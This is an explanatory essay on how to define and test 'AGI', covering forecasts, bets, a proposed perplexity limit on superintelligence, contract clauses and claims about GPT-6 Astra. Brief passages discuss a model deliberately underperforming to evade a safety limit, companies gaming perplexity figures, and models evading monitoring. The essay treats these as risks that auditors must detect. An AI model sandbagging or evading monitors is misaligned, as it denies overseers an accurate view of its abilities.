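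In June 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI, which the question defines by four tests, was February 7, 2027. By September the median had moved to April 16, 2027. Half of the probability lay between January 2026 and May 2030. This range reflects uncertainty about testing as well as technology, because a system might be able to pass all four tests long before anyone asked it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. People who quote the median as "the date of AGI" are quoting a forecast of when someone will confirm that a system has passed these tests. Passing them would not show that the system could do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires.

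### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took their tasks from two earlier essays by Marcus, a prominent skeptic of the current approach to AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects faster progress. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately.
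2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters.
3. Write engaging short biographies without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
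8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. At these odds, Brundage needs at least a 10 in 11 chance of success (about 91 percent) to break even, so the bet shows how confident he was. In an early forecast from January 2025 on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave him a 17 percent chance of winning, but AI has improved a lot since then.

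Brundage can't win unless a system completes at least one of tasks 7 to 9, which require achievements of prize quality, because there are only seven other tasks. In a comment under Marcus and Brundage's article, a reader objected that very few people could manage any of the three, and that success would show substantially more than AGI. This is a good objection to using the list as a test of AGI, but it is less damaging to the bet, because Marcus and Brundage wrote that the criteria also came from proposals about matching leading humans.

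The judges will have to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means. They can't wait for real prizes, because a Nobel Prize often comes decades after the discovery and a jury may refuse to consider a machine's work. They could ask critics to compare anonymous books with recent winners. Marcus, who has already discounted some AI proofs, might still disagree with Brundage about what counts as a "paradigm-shifting" discovery.

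Another gap in the wording is the plural "AI systems". The bet depends on whether they can perform eight tasks, so read literally, eight specialized programs would win it, although they would be poor evidence of generality. Metaculus avoided this by requiring a single system. A panel could adopt the same rule, but it should tell both sides before the results come in.

### A limit on superintelligence

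The other three criteria reward someone for reaching a capability, but a criterion can also require developers to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

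Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers then give it text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and

perplexity = e^L

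Suppose the right tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. The same calculation works for any average loss:

| Average loss | Calculation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | e^2.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | e^1.8 | 6.0 |

Lower is better, so a limit would be a value that companies agree not to go below.

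Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text and that other methods mainly harness it. He thinks perplexity tracks this underlying source of progress rather than individual skills. He also published OpenAI's own measurements, although they show competitors where the company stands. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed this and called perplexity a natural measure for limits.

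Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. In this second stage of training, models practice tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for success.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the later model o3 scored 149, again with about the same loss as GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

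Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated the size of this gap from reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit could roughly halve the speed of progress but not stop it. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a limit gives companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

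Kaplan expects that shift of effort and considers it dangerous. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, with almost no effort. One crude way is to average the trained model's predictions with a flat distribution that gives every token the same tiny probability. This roughly halves the probability of most correct tokens, so the loss rises by about ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 6 becomes nearly 12. The model still ranks the possible next tokens in the same order, and the company can remove the averaging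 at any time.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an even simpler example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would notice this. They would have more trouble with a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, because the company might have good technical reasons to do so.

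Even honest companies may report figures that can't be compared. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 500. One divides the page into 250 tokens, so its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. The other uses 200 longer tokens, so its average is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

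Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people", because its calculation doesn't involve people. No value marks the point at which a model becomes smarter than its developers. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is detached from evaluations that companies can act on, that nobody knows how low it can go, that comparing companies by it is difficult, and that it omits advances outside pretraining.

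Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit. They argue that an incomplete limit can slow progress and give companies a standard to improve. They think a shared test text would be easy to arrange and that companies would probably get caught if they cheated badly. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. If so, the limit would not stop companies from building the systems it is meant to delay, even if they applied it honestly.

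The proposal so far lacks most of what a resolution criterion needs. Pachocki wants companies to stay within common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone", but he doesn't specify the milestone. Larsen and colleagues point out that he also doesn't say who would judge whether it has been met. Kaplan has offered to work on shared measures, and would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These three are closer to what people worry about, but each needs its own test.

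### Easy to check or close to the concept

A profit figure and a perplexity score are easy to check, but they are poor measures of a system's general ability, since either can change while that ability stays the same. An expert panel can consider everything people mean by "AGI", including abilities the parties didn't foresee when they signed the contract. But until the panel decides, the parties have to guess how it will rule.

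| Criterion | How someone checks it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Looks at a calendar | AI arrives earlier or later than expected |
| Profit | Reads the accounts | A narrow system earns it, or competition prevents it |
| Perplexity | Runs the model on an agreed text | Progress comes from later training |
| List of tests | Runs every test on one system | Nobody runs them, or models have seen the answers |
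| Expert panel | Waits for its decision | Nobody can predict the decision |

A criterion can use a test for clear results and a panel for close ones. The parties can make the panel more predictable by asking it to judge five existing systems before they sign. If the panel explains why it rejected the best of them, both sides learn roughly how strict it is. OpenAI and Microsoft could have published such rulings in 2025 without declaring AGI.

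The right safeguards also depend on who gains if the criterion is judged to be met. Under the AGI clause, that judgment would have freed OpenAI from payments, so Microsoft had to worry about exaggerated results, for example from a model trained on the test. Under a safety limit, the same judgment requires the developer to stop, so outsiders have to worry about a model that performs below its ability. Secret questions help against exaggeration but do little about deliberate underperformance. To detect that, auditors need access to the model itself and time to try to draw out any abilities the company has hidden.

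### A checklist and a rewritten clause

Before signing, it is worth asking:

1. What is the rule for, and would both sides accept the result if someone met it in an unexpected way?
2. Which system counts, and what evidence decides?
3. Who judges, who chooses the judges, and who can ask for a ruling?
4. When does the test take place, when does the rule expire, and from which day does a decision apply?
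5. What happens if the result is close or the judges can't agree?
6. What replaces a test that disappears or leaks?
7. Who gains from a yes or a no, and how could they influence the result?

As of October 2025, Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights were to last until OpenAI declared AGI and a panel verified it. The version below instead uses the test of 500 computer tasks in 50 occupations.

> Microsoft's exclusive rights end on the day a three-person panel certifies that a single OpenAI system has passed the 500-task test, or on December 31, 2032, whichever comes first. Either company may request one test a year. Each company appoints one panelist, and those two choose the third. No panelist may have a financial interest in either company. OpenAI submits a fixed version of its system, and the panel then draws the tasks. The system passes if it succeeds on more than 272 tasks and fails if it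 succeeds on fewer than 228. Otherwise, the panel draws 500 new tasks, and the system passes if it succeeds on more than 500 of the combined 1,000. If a task becomes public before the test, the panel replaces it with another from the same occupation. If the panel does not certify a pass within 90 days, the exclusive rights continue until a later test or the final date.

The range from 228 to 272 allows for chance in the draw, as the grey zone did for the list of 200 tasks. The panel, unlike a researcher, has to reach an answer, so the second draw settles every close case.

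OpenAI and Microsoft can both work out what any result means for them. If OpenAI's system succeeds on 260 tasks in the first draw and 236 in the second, for a total of 496, Microsoft keeps its exclusive rights for at least another year unless the final date comes first. The clause no longer contains the word "AGI", and someone who thinks AGI requires a body or goals of its own may consider the test irrelevant.

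## Judging an announcement that the term now applies

Most claims about AGI reach the public without a contract, a panel or an agreed test, so readers have to work out what the claim means and how far the evidence supports it. Brockman's and Huang's statements after the release of GPT-6 Astra are a good example, because much of the evidence is public and some of it comes from independent testers.

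### What Brockman and Huang claimed

At the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI President Greg Brockman said that people might one day trace the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "I think it might be about this model," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there, I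 think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold".

On September 6, Huang wrote on X, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data center. OpenAI announced the model from its official account with benchmark results and did not use the term "AGI".

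These statements contain three claims, which need different evidence:

- **Astra is AGI.** Huang asserted this, and Brockman gave it as his personal opinion. Anyone can test it once they have a definition.
- **We are in the AGI era.** Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, treats this as a judgment about history that leaves far more room for interpretation than the technical claim about Astra. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compares it to the start of the smartphone era, since the first smartphone didn't need every feature of today's phones. Historians may agree with Brockman one day, but no test result could contradict him now.
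- **One of three successive models will cross most people's threshold.** This claim is about people as well as models. A pollster could ask a large sample what an AI would have to do to count as AGI, and testers could then check how many of those standards each model meets.

The AGI Society found that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web writes that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase about systems that are generally smarter than humans, but that phrase includes neither a test nor a threshold.

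Huang and Brockman had both been more specific earlier in the year. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's post did not mention his March standard, an AI that can create a company worth $1 billion. In the spring, Brockman had predicted an AGI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer (StationLM, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). That standard is demanding and fairly easy to test, and he could have compared Astra with it in September.

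### What Astra did, and under what conditions

The main results come from two sources, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Tasks | Score | Who reported it, and the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% | ARC Prize, with its standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The same games | 99.9% | ARC Prize, with an adapter for OpenAI's models |
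| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | OpenAI, best result at any level of reasoning effort |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | OpenAI, as above |
| AutomationBench | Office procedures | 41.4% | OpenAI, as above |

In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Using the adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

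The standard harness score is the right one for ranking models, because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. The adapter score is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game doesn't lose their train of thought after every move.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, and The Next Web's headline understates the model's contribution. Testers could run Sol with the adapter to measure how much the adapter contributes. If Sol also scored above 90 percent, the headline would be right.

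Astra also needed the adapter to beat the human median on 96 percent of the levels, with about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median among those who completed each level, so Astra was compared only with successful players.

Wu takes Astra's lower scores as a sign that it does very well when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails in long procedures with vague goals. This is plausible, but OpenAI's tables contain no human scores, so they don't show whether an experienced office worker would score above 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

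The tables do include other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra on AutomationBench, at 31.4 percent, but higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, at 65.0 percent to Astra's 57.2 percent. Anyone who calls Astra AGI should be able to say whether Fable 5.1 is AGI too and, if not, what it lacks, but neither Brockman nor Huang did so.

### Crediting the right model

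Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof is good evidence of what AI can do in 2026, so Brockman could cite it to support his claim of an AGI era, but it is not evidence that Astra can make such a discovery.

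OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best proven bound had been 246 for more than ten years, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that a month before the launch, OpenAI had also credited Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Someone whose definition requires independence would still need to know how much people contributed, because "helped" can describe a small part of the work or nearly all of it.

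Skeptics can also cite evidence from the wrong model. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin as saying that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", and describes a test he ran. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because the test didn't use Astra, whose main improvement was in using computers, it is weak evidence about that model.

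The AGI Society's comparison relies on Turing test results from earlier GPT models. A newer model can usually do what its predecessor could. But developers also change a model's style, which matters a great deal when a judge is trying to spot the machine, so a new test would be better evidence.

### Verdicts by definition

Some people had published their criteria before Astra existed. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, applies criteria from August 2025 and concludes that Astra is AGI, at the lowest of four grades. In a comment reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

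| Definition or standard | Was Astra AGI in September 2026? | Reason, or missing data |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: open-ended use of language | Yes | The first large language models already qualified |
| Forrester: "competent" AGI | Yes, barely | It builds tools and learns within a session |
| Bach: learns from limited data | No | It needed vast amounts of training |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No | Marcus knew of no success at any of them |
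| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as people | Not shown | It learned games efficiently, but skills outside them need testing |
| Brockman, spring 2026: almost any intellectual computer task | Probably not | It failed more than half of AutomationBench |
| Huang, March 2026: could build a $1 billion company | Cannot be settled | Nobody had seen an AI do it |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Cannot be settled | Comparisons with workers in most occupations |
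| Levels of AGI, Competent | Cannot be settled | Comparisons with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks |
| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Cannot be settled | Results in all ten, beside a sample of educated adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten domains | Cannot be settled | A score in every domain |

Researchers wrote several of the definitions at the bottom of the table to make AGI measurable, but these definitions can't settle whether the term applies because the measurements are missing. Further argument about the word won't supply those measurements, but OpenAI could by running the tests.

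Sometimes one test would be enough to reject the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain, so a single clear weakness rules out AGI by their definition. The obvious place to start is storing memories, where GPT-5 scored zero. A tester could decide whether Astra may consult notes it saved earlier, then teach it some facts, start a new session and ask about them.

The Forrester analysts deserve credit for publishing their criteria 13 months in advance. But their general definition requires software to act autonomously and across domains, while their lowest grade, "competent AGI", requires only that it act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system can therefore earn that grade without being autonomous or general. The analysts also combine results from two test conditions. They mention software libraries that Astra wrote while playing alongside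 its score of 62.7 percent, as evidence that it builds tools, but ARC Prize observed those libraries in a different harness, in which Astra could run its own code.

Personal impressions need the same care. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The missing spark counts against Astra under a definition that requires creativity. The first remark is harder to interpret, because a system that did everything Goertzel can do, only faster, would meet almost any definition of human-level AI, while one that did a small part of it would not.

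Halperin prefers to look at real (after-inflation) interest rates. He estimates that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to them. If investors expected AI to raise growth by five or ten points, real rates would be far higher than they are today. Astra hardly moved them. Investors have a reason to judge carefully because they lose money when they are wrong. But their trades reflect AI's expected effect on the economy, and a system could meet most of the definitions in the table and still be too expensive to speed up growth.

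### Rating the definition before the system

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure for disputes of this kind. Its user begins with the definition instead of the system, and rates it low, partial or high on five criteria, with a written reason for each:

1. **Testability.** Competent people could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
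2. **Generality.** It requires a range of abilities that nobody can adjust after seeing the results, or success under conditions for which the system did not prepare.
3. **Autonomy.** It states whether the system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. **Comparison.** It specifies the people or the standard that the system has to match.
5. **Stability.** The threshold exists in advance, and any change leaves a record and applies only to later results.

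The user then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements that the procedure is meant to expose.

As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones tests the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on levels of capability, psychological profiles or efficient learning, and there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers to judge it by the economic definitions. The paper also includes the position that "AGI" is not a useful term, and people who hold it decline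 to judge the claim.

Aguilera Briones rates the family of definitions that supports the claim as partial on testability and low on generality, autonomy and comparison. Its supporters can pick tasks on which a system does well and leave open which humans the system has to beat.

A single author chose, sorted and rated the definitions, then applied them to the claim. The paper acknowledges this and calls for independent raters, who might well disagree. The example that represents task performance is also the author's reconstruction, and a supporter of that approach could have written a stronger one. The claim about 500 computer tasks in 50 occupations, for instance, fixes both the tasks and the people in advance.

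The demonstration also relies on sources from 2024 and 2025. Its evidence on efficient learning included the best score on ARC-AGI-2 in a 2025 competition, which was 24 percent. Astra has since scored 95 percent on the same test. Someone who repeated the exercise today might still reach the same verdict, but would need other reasons.

Aguilera Briones's rating excludes uses of "AGI" that have no measurable content, so it would not cover the September announcements. The questions about interests and certification still apply to them. Huang certified Astra himself, and The Next Web reports that Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in it in February. Neither The Next Web nor Aguilera Briones treats such an interest as proof that a claim is false, but it is a good reason to give more weight to ARC Prize's measurements than to Huang's opinion.

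### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Astra's result also raises the question of what people may change after a system passes a test. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice as systems caught up.

| Version | Tasks | How systems beat it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Find the rule behind a few small picture puzzles and apply it to a new one | After five years, OpenAI's o3 preview did well by reasoning at length before it answered |
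| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | More complex puzzles of the same kind | Programs that improved their answers step by step made progress, and models with strong coding skills then mastered it |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal | Astra reached 99.9 percent after six months, with an adapter |

The o3 preview cost roughly $2,000 per task in December 2024, according to TBPN Digest (2026). By March 2026 ARC Prize had set a limit of $10,000 for an official test run, but all the Astra runs it published in September cost more. The main theme of the 2025 competition was the step-by-step method, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a refinement loop. The winning entry spent only 20 cents per task to reach its 24 percent.

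Models reached high scores fastest on the third version. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. By November 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 percent in ARC Prize's *Results*. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95 percent is in line with its adapter score, so the other high scores may also depend on adapters.

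When ARC Prize launched the third version, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra passed. The warning is consistent with the statement in an earlier announcement, quoted by The Decoder, that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", though some readers may suspect an excuse. Failing ARC-AGI-3 can show that a system is not AGI, but passing it removes only one reason for saying it is not.

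The verdict also depends on the harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. Someone who accepts this condition can cite that score as a reason to say that Astra was not AGI, but someone who thinks a system may use whatever memory its developer provides cannot.

ARC Prize's revisions do well on Aguilera Briones's criterion of stability. Each version has a number, the old scores remain public, and a new version doesn't change what a model achieved on the previous one. Huang's standards have changed without such a record. According to Wu, Huang suggested in 2024 that AI might pass almost any human exam within five years, if that was what AGI meant. In March 2026 he accepted the $1 billion company as the standard. TechSpot reports that on an earnings call covering the quarter that ended in August, he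 called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. He then announced AGI without giving a standard for it.

### Revisions that risk something

A good record shows that someone has changed a test, but not whether the change was an improvement. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this in 1970. He noted that when an observation contradicts a theory, scientists usually keep the theory and revise some assumption around it. He called a series of such revisions progressive if it predicts new facts and some of those predictions are confirmed, and degenerating if it only explains away what has already gone wrong.

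Astronomers in the 1840s knew Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that place. If he had instead supposed a planet that no telescope could detect, he would have protected Newton's theory just as well without making a prediction that observers could test.

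A definition contains no predictions, and as Aguilera Briones points out, no result can refute it. Lakatos's rule applies instead to the claims people make about a test, such as "a system that passes this can cope with unfamiliar situations".

ARC Prize has made several such claims. It predicted that the best models would do badly at first on the third version of its test, and they did. This prediction carried little risk, since designers can try existing models on a test before publishing it. ARC Prize took a greater risk when it predicted that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. It reports that this prediction was wrong, because the best models play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand it.

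The boldest prediction concerns work outside the games. In March 2026, TBPN Digest reports, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop argued that the tests reveal gaps in AI's abilities before those abilities become useful in business. He expected the third version to signal when AI agents could operate effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar domains. If he was right, models that do better on ARC-AGI-3 should also do better at unfamiliar office work. OpenAI's tables allow a rough check on three models, using Astra's score in the standard harness:

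| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 41.4% | 59.3% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three tests, as Knoop would expect. But Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's, while its score on Agents' Last Exam was only about six points higher. The matching order is also weak evidence, because there are only three models and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Knoop's prediction has some support on AutomationBench and little on Agents' Last Exam.

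After Astra passed, ARC Prize cautioned that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. This is true, but it means a high score shows less than Knoop had expected. Bauschard reports that Knoop now sees invention as the major remaining gap and that a fourth version of the test will focus on it. By Lakatos's standard, the new version will be progressive if its designers predict what else a model that fails it will be unable to do, and some of those predictions come true.

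People who announce AGI can take the same kind of risk by making predictions that could fail. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman once expected AGI to come in one big moment but now thinks it has come in pieces. The change is reasonable, since the moment never came. But so far his new view only explains the disagreement that his earlier view did not predict. He could add a prediction, for example that by the end of 2027 a model will complete 95 percent of AutomationBench without human help. Huang could return to his March standard and give a date by which AI agents will have built a company worth $1 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thinks such a company is possible in theory but "a hypothetical" until someone sees one.

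Those who deny that AGI has arrived face the same demand. The Forrester analysts accuse Marcus of helping to write the definition based on a well-educated adult and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. The accusation of shifting is mostly unfounded, because he and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, before the definition and long before Astra. But the bet is much harder to satisfy than the definition. Marcus could remove the doubt by saying what he would conclude about a model that got full marks in all ten of the definition's domains but failed the bet.

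The demand for invention needs the same treatment. Bauschard describes a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity. Success would be extraordinary evidence of invention, but failure would not show that a system falls below the human level, because almost every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed too. Astra has already helped to prove a new result about prime numbers. Critics who prefer an easier test could say now whether that counts as invention and, if it doesn't, describe a result that would.

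## Deciding whether to keep, divide or replace the term

Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI depended on the definition, and under several definitions nobody could tell. People dissatisfied with this can keep "AGI" and accept some disagreement, divide it with qualifiers such as "text-only", or replace it with more specific terms.

### Replacing it with milestones

In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that it is time to move on from the term "AGI". She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Such a term is useful from a distance, just as a driver in Rome can follow a sign to "the Alps" but a hiker already in the mountains needs the name of a valley. In the early 2000s, every AI system was far from meeting any definition of AGI, so working towards any of them meant heading in roughly the same direction. If AI had then progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse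 to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, systems might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

AI has developed unevenly, and today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. Toner imagines three people who talk about AGI and think they mean the same thing. One means OpenAI's model o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilization without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness.

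Toner finds that people mostly use "AGI" to make two predictions. The first is that AI still has a lot of room to improve, which they can say directly. The second is that life will change abruptly once AI reaches a certain point. For the second, she recommends naming the point and explaining why it would matter, and she suggests four milestones.

| Milestone | Possible consequence, according to Toner | Does today's AI clearly fall short? | What the phrase leaves open |
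|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | An intelligence explosion | Yes, people still steer much of the work | Whether approving a budget counts as research |
| AI as adaptable as humans | Massive, permanent job loss | Disputed | Which people, which tasks and how much practice |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI could dispense with people | Yes, people supply its chips and energy | How long it would have to last without help |
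| Conscious AI | People should treat AI very differently | Disputed | What observation would show consciousness |

Automated research and self-sufficiency are more clearly defined than AGI, because anyone can name systems that don't meet them and explain why. "As adaptable as humans" has the same gaps as "human-level", and consciousness is harder to test than most definitions of AGI.

Even the best of the four needs more work before someone could bet on it. Hendrycks and colleagues define a similar milestone, "Recursive AI", as AI that independently carries out the whole cycle of AI research and development and produces markedly more advanced systems without human input. Google DeepMind did not meet this standard in September 2026, when people still took a substantial part in most of its coding. But suppose a program designs and trains, without help, a slightly better handwriting reader over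 a weekend. It has automated a complete research project, and only the word "markedly" keeps it from qualifying. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't say whether it counts as human input if a lab's staff only approve the computing budget.

Toner's approach helps with such cases because she attaches a consequence to each milestone. If the worry is that progress could escape human control, the handwriting reader is irrelevant, and the budget matters only if the staff could realistically refuse it. The term "AGI" alone doesn't settle which cases matter, since people expect so many different things to follow from it.

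For people who expect AI to transform the world, Toner also suggests more vivid milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Hardly anyone could dispute whether that had happened, but it would come very late as a warning.

Toner makes an exception for "superintelligence", which she considers fuzzy but still distant enough to be a useful signpost. A reader who commented on her essay disagreed, having already seen misleading definitions of it. The exception has since become harder to defend. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence, and applying such limits requires deciding what counts as superintelligence. The best models also far outperform most people at mathematics, yet none of the six that Epoch AI tested that month met its standard for an employee. If "superintelligence" means AI that is far smarter than people in "most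 or all ways", as Toner puts it, a system could soon qualify under "most" but not under "all", the same kind of ambiguity that made "AGI" misleading.

### Replacing it as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object less to the word than to organizing a whole field around it. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

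- **Illusion of consensus:** people share a word and assume that they share a goal.
- **Bad science:** vague concepts make it hard to say what an experiment tested.
- **Presumed neutrality:** researchers treat choices about values as technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck decides which goals the field adopts.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
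- **Exclusion:** the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by "generality", including handling many tasks, handling many types of data, coping with unseen data and surprising people. A lab that promises "more general" AI has not specified which of these it means, and improving one may not improve the others.

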